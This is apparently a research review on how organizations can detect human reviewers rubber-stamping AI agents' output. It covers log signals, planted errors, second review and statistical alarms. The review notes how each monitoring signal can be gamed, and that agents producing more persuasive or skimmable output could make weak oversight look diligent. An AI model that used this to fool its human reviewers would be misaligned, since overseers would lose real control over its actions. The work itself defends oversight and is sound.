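A single case can prove that nominal review exists and show how an organization produces it. The Cigna records also firmly limit how much checking could have taken place. But they cover only two months at one insurer, so they can't show a trend or how common the practice is. Muney said his team had built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, another large insurer. UnitedHealthcare said its technology supports fast and lawful coverage decisions, but did not directly say whether it used such a system.

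Cases become public when damaging records exist and somebody obtains them. ProPublica could calculate a doctor's workload because Cigna had counted it and former employees were willing to explain the figures. An insurer that kept no such counts could review claims just as carelessly and leave no evidence. Extreme figures also make better stories, and careful review rarely attracts an investigation. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each case and misses half the errors may do more harm in total, but her work is unlikely to be exposed.

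The more encouraging studies also have a selection problem. An agency that lets researchers compare its algorithm's scores with its employees' decisions is probably more open to criticism than most, and may also supervise its staff better. The Allegheny study also depended on luck, because the fault created errors that the researchers could later identify.

A regulator could get less biased evidence by choosing insurers or agencies at random and requesting the same records from each, including a sample of case files for experts to judge. It could also request several years of records on the same reviewers. Cigna produces monthly scorecards, so it may already have a long history of each doctor's pace.

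## Which signals in the logs reveal nominal review

An organization that keeps its review logs for several years can use them to track how often reviewers approve suggestions, how long they take, what they open, what they change afterwards and how much they write, all without interrupting anyone's work. These figures help only if they are linked to the catch rate. The logs can't establish that link, so the evidence has to come from studies in which somebody knew which suggestions were wrong. Few such studies exist, and most compare different people over an hour or so. Almost nobody has tested whether any of these figures falls over the years as the same person's catch rate falls.

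### Acceptance rates, runs and differences between reviewers

No particular acceptance rate shows that review has become nominal. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of plans, and a perfect reviewer would accept 99% of the suggestions from an agent that is right 99% of the time. The trend in the acceptance rate can show when something changed, but a better agent or easier work would produce the same trend as careless review.

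There is some evidence that people who accept more suggestions also miss more errors. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 programming students a code-completion tool that, without their knowledge, occasionally suggested a deliberately wrong line, such as one that counted down when the program needed to count up. Students who accepted a larger share of all suggestions with the tab key also tended to accept a larger share of the wrong ones (rank correlation 0.73, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly).

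Part of this correlation would appear even if nobody read the suggestions. A student who accepts four in five suggestions without reading them will accept about four in five of the wrong ones, so a class of students who all accepted at random, but at different rates, would show a strong correlation. The students who accepted the fewest suggestions would have the best catch rates, but they would reject correct suggestions just as often as wrong ones. Among people who do the same task with the same tool, a high acceptance rate therefore helps identify who is likely to let errors through, but not who is paying attention.

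The acceptance rate also needs the right denominator. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a proposal for measuring how companies use AI, argues that a log must distinguish work that a person reviewed and accepted from work that went ahead without review. It also reports that research on organizations has converged on two indicators of calibrated trust: how often people override recommendations and how accurate those overrides are. Override accuracy can mislead because it also rises when reviewers start objecting only to blatant errors.

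An unbroken run of approvals can reveal a lapse that a monthly average hides. Suppose a reviewer makes 1,000 decisions a month, normally accepts 87.5% of suggestions, and one afternoon approves 100 in a row without reading them. Her monthly acceptance rate rises only to about 88.8%. But if her decisions were independent, a run of 100 would occur by chance in about one month in 5,500. If 10% of the suggestions were wrong, she approved about ten errors during the run.

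The same test is nearly useless when acceptance is already very high. A developer who approves 97% of prompts has roughly a three-in-four chance of approving at least 100 in a row somewhere in 1,000 decisions, however carefully she reads. Routine work also tends to come in batches, which makes long runs even more common. No study seems to have compared the length of runs with the catch rate.

If the organization assigns suggestions at random, comparing reviewers with one another is more informative than following a single rate. Everyone gets the same mix from the same agent, so an improvement in the agent can't explain why one reviewer accepts more than her colleagues, although chance can. If each reviewer sees 200 suggestions and the true acceptance rate is 87.5% for all of them, most will accept between about 83% and 92%. A reviewer who accepts 97% deserves a closer look, though she may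 only be less fussy about style. The comparison also won't reveal a decline if the whole team becomes careless together.

A reviewer who knows that her manager watches these figures can reject a few harmless suggestions every day. This lowers her acceptance rate, breaks up her runs of acceptances and moves her closer to the team average, but she catches no additional errors.

### Decision time

The decision time in a log often includes waiting as well as reading. Meta (2022) separates the two in its engineers' code reviews. "Time In Review" is how long a change waits for a reviewer to act, and "Eyeball Time" is how long reviewers spend looking at it. Meta wanted to shorten the wait, and it tracked Eyeball Time to make sure engineers didn't start approving changes unread. It added a feature that offers reviewers another change as soon as they finish one, which raised the number of review actions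 per day by 17%. Meta doesn't report whether Eyeball Time then changed, or whether changes with less Eyeball Time contain more missed bugs.

The evidence that longer reading means better review is mixed. In Hutchison and colleagues' experiment, students who waited longer before responding to suggestions accepted somewhat fewer wrong ones, but the correlation was only −0.26, which could be chance in a group of 55. Students who waited less also ran their code more often, so some may have checked suggestions by running the program instead of reading them.

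The link was stronger in *Looks Fine to Me*, the October 2026 study of people supervising coding agents. Its 36 programmers each completed six short Python tasks. In two, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. In two others, the code visibly failed the checks, and in the last two it was correct. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognized a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into fixing the defect, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent reviewing the code.

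Programmers who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. How fast they typed and how far they moved the cursor made no difference. If a tool for measuring active reading stops its clock when typing stops, it will discard much of the time in which people were probably thinking, but if it keeps the clock running, it will also count breaks.

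Review time can also increase for reasons unrelated to scrutiny. In an experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people took much longer to respond when the AI gave an extremely persuasive explanation, but their decisions were no more accurate overall. An agent that starts writing longer or more forceful justifications could therefore make its reviewers look more diligent.

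If an organization's logs show reviewers spending more time on riskier items, that may not mean they catch more of the AI's errors. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) had 52 people diagnose a made-up bone disease in images of virtual creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was wrong on 12 of 40 images. Some participants were told the disease was mild and promised a small bonus, while the others were told it was life-threatening and promised a bonus three times as large. When using the AI, the high-stakes group took longer than the low-stakes group but followed more of its wrong advice.

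In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct judgment when the AI disagreed, but less likely to switch when the AI was right. Longer decisions may therefore have reflected stubbornness as much as discernment. Johnson concludes that with higher stakes, people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took. The published coefficients suggest only that time made no difference in that group. An extra standard deviation of time multiplied the odds of keeping a correct judgment by 3.09 in the low-stakes group and by about 1 (3.09 × 0.32) in the higher-stakes group.

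A reviewer who slows down for dangerous commands may still approve them. Failing to slow down is more informative, at least for long items. If a reviewer spends 20 seconds on a 10-line change and 20 seconds on a 1,000-line change, she can't have read the longer one. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per claim was strong evidence of nominal review for the same reason. An organization can set a minimum review time for each kind of item, based on how fast people can read it, and count the approvals that took less time. It should first make sure that reviewers aren't reading the item somewhere else, such as in an email or another editor.

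Reviewers can easily fake reading time by leaving an item open before approving it. A minimum-time threshold is therefore most useful for examining records from before reviewers knew about the threshold.

### Evidence opened before deciding

A log can record whether a reviewer opened the patient's file, ran the code or looked at the source the AI cited. These actions reflect the work of review more directly than time spent reviewing does, but counting them can still miss large changes in the catch rate.

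In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers made extra checks about as often in the second round as in the first, but the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Counting checks in a log would not have revealed this improvement.

Programmers got better at choosing checks and interpreting the results. In one task, the agent wrote a billing program that ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a canceled charge wouldn't reveal this. A programmer had to try something like a charge followed by an equal refund, which should have left a balance of zero. Some programmers asked the agent to check its own code or write tests. This would appear in the logs as checking, although the programmer might not know what the tests covered.

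The researchers separated relevant checks from generic ones by reading the programmers' messages and test code. Two people who labeled the same sample agreed on 75% of it. An organization could read a few dozen reviews this way, but reading thousands would be slow.

The absence of any check is more informative than the number of checks. A doctor who never opens the file can't notice that it contradicts the algorithm's answer, unless the decision screen shows the same information. If a redesign puts the important facts on that screen, reviewers will open fewer files without becoming less careful. They can also inflate the count by opening and closing every file without reading it.

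### Edits after acceptance

Some reviewers accept a suggestion first and decide later whether to keep it. The standard example is Ansible Lightspeed, a code-completion service for a language that automates the setup of computers. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 62,099 suggestions shown to 3,910 returning users between April 2023 and May 2024. Users initially accepted 65.9% of them. The researchers then compared each accepted suggestion with the user's later file, using software that finds the longest matching stretches of text and treats the rest as edited.

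They proposed a stricter measure, the strong acceptance rate. It excludes suggestions that users deleted, edited by half or more, or changed by replacing the name of the module, the part that determines what the code does.

| What happened to the suggestion | Number | Share of all suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Initially accepted | 40,938 | 65.9% |
| Then deleted | 7,436 | 12.0% |
| Then edited by half or more | 2,713 | 4.4% |
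| Then given another module, with few other edits | 306 | 0.5% |
| Strongly accepted | 30,483 | 49.1% |

Most of the drop from 65.9% to 49.1% therefore comes from deletions. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that users may have found the gray preview text hard to read, so they accepted a suggestion to look at it properly. If so, the log recorded an acceptance when users were only starting their review. Users may also have been trying out different prompts and discarding the results.

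The strong acceptance rate is a better measure of how much AI code people keep, but nobody graded the suggestions, so its link to the catch rate has not been established. It can count a correct suggestion as a failure. Of the 1,710 suggestions in which users edited the module name, 346 seem to have been edited only because users preferred its short form. It can also count a caught error as an acceptance, since correcting one wrong value may prevent an outage but leave most of the text intact. The same problem arises with AI-drafted clinical notes.

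Fewer edits over time could mean that reviewers have stopped correcting errors or that the tool makes fewer of them. Reviewers who want to look careful can also make trivial edits, such as renaming a variable or rephrasing a sentence. When an agent's command takes effect at once, such as one that deletes a database, edits after acceptance can't show whether anyone reviewed it, because the reviewer can't edit the result.

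### Comments

Reviewers who have stopped looking closely might write fewer or vaguer comments, but many careful reviewers also write nothing. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites studies in which 64.7% of pull requests had no comments and 18% had only an approval such as "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). It also cites research in which about 75% of review comments concerned maintainability issues such as naming and structure, so a reviewer could stop looking for bugs and still write most of her usual comments.

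Some evidence links little review discussion to more defects. McIntosh (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, studied three large software projects and estimated that components with low reviewer involvement had up to five additional defects after release. The study was done long before coding agents, and the link may exist partly because hurried teams both write worse code and discuss it less. But it is one of the few studies that compare a passive signal with defects in real products.

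In *Habituation at the Gate*, people who reviewed agents' pull requests left fewer inline comments per review as they gained experience. *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a September 2026 study of the same 400 reviewers, tested whether the wording of the comments changed too. Yu and colleagues analyzed 10,104 comments with four word-based measures, and none of the measures changed steadily while approvals rose.

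| Measure | What it captures | First tenth of experience | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | How varied the vocabulary is | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| Entropy | How unpredictable the words are, in bits per word | 3.35 | 3.24 |
| Technical specificity | References to code, files or lines, relative to length | 0.075 | 0.076 |
| Constructive specificity | Share of comments with a question, a code block or a verb such as "rename" | 0.733 | 0.707 |

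The median comment was only 11 words long, so there was little text to measure. The flat results could mean that the reviewers who still commented were as thorough as before, or that the measures were too crude to detect a decline.

Yu and colleagues then tried embeddings, which are lists of numbers (384 here) that a language model assigns to texts so that those with similar meanings get similar numbers. They averaged the embeddings of each reviewer's early comments and, separately, those of the late comments. The average distance between the two was 0.444, compared with 0.330 when they shuffled each reviewer's comments at random. The comments had therefore changed, but in different directions for different reviewers. A reviewer who moved from one project to another, or from commenting on tests to commenting on security, would show the same kind of change.

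Finally, they trained a classifier to tell whether five consecutive comments came from the earlier or later part of a reviewer's history. They scored it with F1, which combines two figures. Precision is the share of groups the classifier labeled "late" that really were late, and recall is the share of late groups that it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The embedding classifier had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.88, for an F1 of 0.74. This is only slightly better than the F1 of 0.71 that a program would get by always answering "late", since about 55% of the groups were late (a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 1). Out of 1,000 groups of comments, the classifier would label about 762 as late, but 276 of those would be early. As an alarm, it would go off falsely for about 61% of the early groups.

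Even a perfect score would not have shown that the classifier detects nominal review, because "late" refers only to a position in the reviewer's history. A reviewer who had learned to write sharper comments would count as late too. The study has no data on defects. It found that approval rates tended to change before technical specificity did, so the wording of comments is unlikely to provide an early warning. If organizations began to judge reviewers by their comments, reviewers could have a language model write the comments.

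### Self-reports, gaze and physiology

People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught the errors. After each task in *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers rated how confident they were that the final code met every requirement. They missed 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases (79%) their confidence was 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their results after the first round didn't make their confidence more accurate in the second.

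The programmers' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. The average was 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. The sixteen who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they succeeded. But programmers who generally rated themselves highly didn't tend to spend longer or run more tests, so the ratings aren't a good basis for ranking reviewers. They also gave the ratings after finishing the task, so finding the bug may have made them feel more thorough.

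Surveys ask people to summarize months of checking, which is hard. Many of the careful code reviewers in Wu and colleagues' 2026 survey also approved agent actions without close review, and a single question about whether they check AI output would not have revealed this. Surveys also can't record lapses that people never notice, and employees may give the answer their employer wants.

The 36 programmers wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart and breathing. Across all silent-defect tasks, people who fixed the defect rested their eyes on fewer points per minute than people who missed it (147 compared with 167). But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other rested their eyes on about seven more points per minute during the task they got right. A company that relied on the overall pattern could therefore misjudge a change in one person's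 gaze. The watch data didn't differ reliably between caught and missed defects. Physiological arousal declined gradually over the session, probably because people got used to the laboratory.

The timing of a measurement can affect the result as much as the choice of instrument. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This is weak evidence, because the group with the gap had only six people. If the effect is real, an organization that examines its reviewers just after a public incident will overestimate how many errors they usually catch.

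### The signals that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose

In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues listed several signals for monitoring the people who oversee AI agents. Researchers have tested parts of these proposals, but apparently no one has tested whether any of the signals tracks a reviewer's catch rate over months of use.

One proposal is to watch for review time that falls while approval stays constant, or that fails to grow as the agent's work becomes more complex. The support cited for this proposal includes *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), an experiment that measured response times and how often people followed a simulated AI's wrong or inferior advice. The experiment can relate time to overreliance under a deadline, but it doesn't test whether a reviewer's falling times reveal erosion, since a practiced reviewer who reads faster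 and catches just as much would produce the same pattern as a careless one.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for disagreement that declines over time or as complexity grows. They cite Ancker and colleagues, who found that clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they received more per visit. But fatigue led those clinicians to override more, whereas Mitchell and colleagues expect tired people to override an agent less, which the clinical study doesn't test.

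Two of the signals are their own new proposals. The first is whether reviewers request more information when the stakes rise, on the grounds that someone who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. The results from the 36 programmers suggest that the number of requests alone won't be enough. The second is whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue. Tracking this requires a reliable sign of fatigue, which the smartwatches did not provide.

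The list also includes planted errors and audits of past decisions, which can measure the catch rate directly. Mitchell and colleagues warn that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that a measure tends to lose its value once people have a reason to improve their score on it.

Most signals from an approval log would move together if the agent improved, because reviewers would approve more, read for less time, edit less and comment less. Several such signals that agree are therefore not independent pieces of evidence of erosion. Combining signals is a common recommendation, and it does add information when the signals include outcomes. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, for example, advises managers to monitor response times, reasons for overrides, later safety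 outcomes and differences between roles instead of a single override rate for alerts.

The most useful passive signals are those that improvements in the agent can't easily explain: approvals too fast for anyone to have read the item, decisions made without opening essential evidence, and large differences between reviewers who are randomly assigned suggestions. These signals can reveal some nominal review, but a reviewer who shows none of them may still miss most errors.

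| Signal | Evidence linking it to the catch rate | What else moves it | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of acceptance | People who accept more miss more, partly by arithmetic | The agent's accuracy, the type of task | Reject harmless suggestions |
| Slope of acceptance | None over months of use | Better agents, easier work, staff turnover | Reject more as time passes |
| Long runs of approvals | None | Batches of routine work, a high normal acceptance rate | Reject one item now and then |
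| Spread between reviewers | Same as for the level of acceptance | Chance, taste, unequal work | Stay near the team average |
| Reading time | Weak in one experiment, stronger in another | Stakes, practice, persuasive text, time spent on repairs | Leave the item open |
| Time too short to read the item | Follows from reading speed | Reading the item elsewhere | Wait before approving |
| Growth of time with size and risk | People slowed down for higher stakes but followed more wrong advice | Longer explanations, unfamiliar work | Pause on large items |
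| Evidence opened | The number of checks stayed flat while the catch rate nearly doubled | Evidence already on the screen | Open files and close them |
| Edits after acceptance | None | The tool's quality, personal style | Make cosmetic changes |
| Number of comments | Low involvement went with more defects in older software projects | Code quality, team customs | Add trivial comments |
| Wording of comments | None | New projects and topics | Use a language model |
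| Confidence | High even when people missed defects | Personality, skill | Report high confidence |
| Self-rated thoroughness | Higher when the same person fixed a defect | Knowing that one has found a bug | Give a high rating |
| Gaze and physiology | No reliable link | The task, the person, getting used to the setting | Hard to game, but of little use |

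## Measuring the catch rate directly with planted errors, second reviews and withheld suggestions

An approval log contains reviewers' decisions but not the right answers. An organization can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting known mistakes among the real suggestions and counting how many the reviewers stop. Airports have used this method for at least twenty years, so there is good evidence on how well it works and when its results are misleading.

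### Planted weapons at airports

Many airports use threat image projection, which adds pre-recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the images of passengers' bags. As Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, these systems add a fictional threat to 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was fictional. If it was, she inspects the bag again without it; otherwise, the bag gets a closer search. The system records each fictional threat as a hit or a miss, and the European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

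Buser and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners caught 79% of those items. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on planted threats had about 46% higher odds of catching a real one, roughly the difference between catching 79% and 85%. The scores therefore did reflect some ability to detect real items, although Buser and colleagues also mention an earlier study that found a moderate correlation between the two measures in one data set and none in another.

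Scores were higher on planted threats than in covert tests, so a screener who catches 90% of the planted threats probably catches a smaller share of real ones. One reason is that some planted images look fake, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. For *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested 83 professional screeners on 600 planted images. About one in six had a badly aligned threat, which was easier to spot. The researchers estimate that without this flaw, the miss rate at the airport that supplied the images would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. A bias of that size matters little for tracking change if it stays the same from year to year.

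Familiarity is a bigger problem for detecting erosion. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average hit rate on planted threats rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled or started to recognize the images. The airport's two libraries held about 500 objects, each shown from four angles, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year. A screener who saw the average number of planted threats throughout would have met each object about four times. That doesn't seem enough to memorize them all, but Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. If screeners had become less vigilant, growing familiarity with the planted threats could have hidden the decline by keeping their scores flat.

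### Known-answer items in data labeling

Companies that pay people to label data for machine learning often check the work with "gold questions", items with known answers that workers usually can't distinguish from the rest. A content moderation platform could do the same by sending moderators posts that experts have already judged, each with a deliberately wrong label presented as the model's.

A known-answer item tests attention only if an inattentive person would get it wrong. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of the field, cites research that found the method is most at risk in tasks where one answer is far more common than the others. Suppose 95% of an AI's suggestions are correct, and a company draws its known-answer items from them at random. A reviewer who approves everything will score about 95%. The company should deliberately include enough wrong suggestions and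 report the catch rate for them separately.

Workers who know about the test may also adjust their effort to it. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, modeled a company that pays annotators a bonus if they do well enough on gold questions. Because the annotators respond strategically, adding gold questions helps much less than ordinary statistics would suggest. In the model, quadrupling the number of gold questions cuts the company's loss from imperfect monitoring by only a little more than half. They conclude that gold questions need highly certain answers and the same format as ordinary items. Certainty matters in AI review too, because if a competent reviewer could defend the planted "error", the test would count her reasonable decision to accept it as a miss.

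Known-answer items can also improve the work. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, asked online workers to draw boxes around all the faces in photographs. They tried five standard methods of raising quality, including bonuses and splitting up the task. Only known-answer items with feedback helped. The best version, which added warnings and bonuses tied to the results, raised accuracy by 7.5% over the baseline.

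### Designing plants for AI suggestions

The best source of realistic planted errors is the AI's own past mistakes that somebody discovered later. The organization can change the names and details but keep the AI's usual wording and layout. It should plant both common errors and the kinds it most fears, and report the catch rate for each separately. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend using a large library of representative threats and accounting for how difficult each one is. Assigning planted errors to months at random also helps account for difficulty, because it makes it unlikely that one month gets all the easy ones.

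Software should also choose at random when each planted error appears and who sees it. If a manager plants errors by hand on quiet afternoons, the test measures the catch rate only for quiet afternoons. Random placement spreads the errors over the whole shift, so the same data can show whether reviewers catch fewer of them near the end.

A planted error must not cause harm if the reviewer misses it. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, the dangerous command was only text on the screen. A company could have its tool display a fake command, record the reviewer's decision, reveal that the command was fake and then show the real one. Planted errors in drafts and code are harder to contain because other people may read or copy them. If a clinical note contains a planted wrong dose, the software must hold the note until it has removed the error, and planting should stop automatically if that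 mechanism fails.

The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew about the planted threats. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) also told their participants about planted targets, because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists. An organization can tell its staff that it plants errors, roughly how many, and what it does with the results, without identifying the plants in advance. It should reveal each one right after the reviewer decides on it. Otherwise a developer who refuses a command that would send passwords to a stranger might assume it was a test and fail to report a real attack.

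Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed plants to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A single miss is weak evidence, since a reviewer with a steady catch rate of 80% misses one plant in five. Buser and colleagues calculated how many plants are needed to compare individuals reliably. In the first half-year, 93 were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. By the last half-year, the same reliability took 189 plants, because most screeners were scoring near the top and differed less. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if the scores have consequences for individuals. By then that took 324 plants, and more than four in five screeners had seen fewer.

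Reviewers may also learn to recognize the planted errors. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that workers flag gold questions drawn from a small, repeated pool. An organization can test for this by comparing catch rates on new and reused plants of similar difficulty. If reviewers catch 75% of the new ones and 90% of the reused ones, the organization should stop using the old plants and disregard the higher figure.

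### Plants that make reviewers more vigilant

Planting errors makes them more common, which can change the catch rate being measured. In one of the experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people searched for rare letters among similar ones. Adding 50 planted targets to 150 real displays raised detection of the real targets from 68.7% to 74.4%. In another experiment, people searched for two kinds of target, and planting only one kind didn't help them find the other. Planting badly named variables therefore probably won't help code reviewers notice leaked passwords.

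In those experiments, people rarely reported a target that wasn't there, with or without plants. Chen and Howe got a less favorable result when they compared planted targets with double reading in simulated cancer screening. The plants raised the share of displays with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of their two experiments, hits and false alarms both rose, with no convincing gain in sensitivity. In the other, people took 22.8 seconds to clear a display instead of 13.5. Only seven pairs of people did the initial double reading in each experiment, and no workplace would plant errors in 40% of its items. Still, an organization should have experts grade some of the real suggestions that reviewers reject, in case planted errors make reviewers reject more correct work.

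Feedback can have the opposite effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications and found that people were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, and that this shift was larger when they got feedback after every item. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. This suggests telling reviewers how they did on the planted errors, but not confirming every routine approval.

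Planting errors should affect reviewers more when real errors are rare. If 5% of suggestions are wrong, adding one planted error per 100 reviews raises the share of errors only to about 6%. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, planting dangerous commands at the same rate makes them about 100 times as common. The measured catch rate then applies to reviewers who often see dangerous commands, and it may fall if planting stops. An organization that plants errors for one month a year could therefore overestimate its catch rate for the other eleven. Planting at a constant rate all year avoids this and keeps the results comparable.

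Revealing each plant immediately also answers part of Bainbridge's objection to artificial failures, because reviewers can then tell the AI's mistakes from the organization's.

### How many plants are enough

Suppose an organization wants to know whether its catch rate has fallen from 80% to 60%. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a change when there was none (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80% power). The standard formula for the number of plants in each period is:

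*n* = [1.96 √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 √(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))]² ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

Here *a* is the old catch rate, *b* is the new one and *m* is their average. For a drop from 0.8 to 0.6, *m* is 0.7 and the formula gives about 82 plants before and another 82 after. If one review in 100 is a plant and each reviewer does 100 reviews a day, one reviewer needs 82 working days to review 82 plants, and a team of ten needs about eight.

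Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70% takes about 294 plants per period. One reviewer would need more than a working year to see that many, while the team would need about six weeks. Planting three errors per 100 reviews, close to the 2.9% at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, would cut one reviewer's time to 98 working days. An organization that wants separate results for routine bugs and dangerous commands needs about 294 plants of each. The team's average can also hide one person's decline, so it can't fully replace individual results.

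### Blind second review

A second reviewer can help estimate the catch rate for real errors instead of planted ones. She checks the same suggestions without seeing the first reviewer's decisions, and a third person confirms which of both reviewers' objections are correct.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 real errors, the second finds 24, and 18 are common to both. The first reviewer found 18 of the second's 24 errors, so her estimated catch rate is 75%. The second found 18 of the first's 30, or 60%. If the first reviewer's 30 errors are 75% of the total, there were 40:

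total errors = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

Together they found 36 different errors, so about four got past both. These counts are too small to give precise estimates. The first reviewer's catch rate is based on only 24 errors, so its true value could be anywhere from about 55% to 88%.

The calculation assumes that an error one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other to find. Chen and Howe cite evidence against this from visual search, where two people tend to miss the same targets. Reviewers of AI suggestions may also make the same mistake because they both read the same fluent but wrong explanation.

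Suppose there were another 20 errors that the AI's explanation hid from both reviewers. The true total would be 60 and the true catch rates 50% and 40%, but the estimates would still be 75% and 60%. If both reviewers came to trust the AI more over the next year, the number of hidden errors might grow from 20 to 30 out of 60. Their true catch rates would fall to 37.5% and 30%. If they still caught the same shares of the other errors, the estimates would not change.

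The method can therefore miss the erosion an organization most needs to detect. It works better if the second reviewer reaches her own answer from the original evidence, without seeing the AI's suggestion. Even then, some errors are hard for everyone, so the estimated catch rates are best treated as upper limits.

### Withheld suggestions

An organization can also hide the AI's suggestion in a random sample of cases and let the reviewer decide alone, while the tool still records the suggestion. Because the sample is random, these cases are similar overall to those where reviewers see the suggestion, so a clear difference in decisions shows how much the AI influences reviewers.

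For example, suppose doctors reading scans give the same answer as the AI in 82% of cases when its answer is hidden and 95% when they can see it. Seeing the answer cuts disagreement from 18% to 5%. If seeing it never turns agreement into disagreement, the doctors give up their own answer in 13 of every 18 cases where they would have disagreed, or 72%. This is reliance as Guo and colleagues define it, and it can't be calculated from the 95% acceptance rate alone.

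Relying on the AI that much may be sensible if the AI is usually right when it and the doctors disagree. To find out, experts have to grade the cases and pick out the ones the AI got wrong. The table shows how often doctors might reach the right answer in those cases.

| | AI's wrong answer hidden | AI's wrong answer shown | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| A year later, if doctors defer more | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
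| A year later, if doctors have lost skill | 45% | 35% | 10 points |

The catch rate with the AI's answer on screen falls to 35% in both later rows, so planted errors alone couldn't distinguish them. The cases with the AI's answer hidden show whether the doctors can still find the right answer by themselves.

Random hiding makes comparisons fair within a year but not between years, because harder scans could also lower unaided accuracy from 60% to 45%. Including some of the same scans every year would help rule this out. The method is also slow. If a reviewer handles 100 cases a day, the tool hides 5% of the suggestions and the AI is wrong 10% of the time, she gets one informative hidden case every two days. Collecting 82 would take her 164 working days, while a team of ten would take about 16.

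Hiding a suggestion may also harm a patient if the AI would have caught something the doctor misses. The tool can reduce this risk by showing the AI's answer after the doctor has recorded her own. Mitchell and colleagues propose regular work without AI to maintain skill, and cases with hidden suggestions could provide that practice as well as the measurement. They also propose letting people choose when to see the AI's output, but this would spoil the measurement because people might do only the easy cases alone.

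Withholding suggestions works for diagnoses and moderation decisions, which a person can make without the AI, but not for permission prompts, because hiding the command leaves nothing to approve. A software company could instead occasionally ask developers to do a randomly chosen task without the agent.

### Turning the results into an alarm

A manager who tests for a decline every week, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, should expect two or three false alarms a year even if the catch rate stays the same. Control charts and cumulative-sum tests are designed for repeated checks.

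The organization plots the weekly catch rate on a control chart and sets a lower limit, usually three standard deviations below the normal rate. A team of ten that gets one planted error per person per day sees 50 in a five-day week. If the team normally catches 80%, the standard deviation of the weekly rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50), or about 5.7 percentage points, so the limit is about 63%. Catching 31 or fewer of the 50 triggers an alert.

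A chart like this treats each week separately, so it is slow to detect a modest decline that continues for months. A cumulative-sum test keeps a running total instead. For example, the total might start at zero, rise by 3 for each missed plant and fall by 1 for each catch, but never go below zero. At a catch rate of 80%, ten plants lower the total by 2 on average, so it stays near zero. At 70%, ten plants raise it by 2, and it eventually reaches the alarm limit. The table shows the average time before each alarm goes off, counting 250 working days to a year.

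| Alarm rule | Catch rate stays at 80% (false alarm) | Falls to 70% | Falls to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly chart, 31 or fewer catches out of 50 | 8 years | 36 working days | 8 working days |
| Running total reaches 44 | 8 years | 19 working days | 7 working days |
| Running total reaches 30 | 1 year | 12 working days | 5 working days |

At the same false-alarm rate, the running total detects the smaller decline in about half the time. Lowering its limit from 44 to 30 detects the decline another week sooner but produces a false alarm about once a year instead of once every eight years. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does and how the organization responds to an alarm. A false alarm takes a few hours if the organization only checks whether the latest planted errors were unusually hard, but is much more disruptive if it halts deployments or sends ten people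 for retraining.

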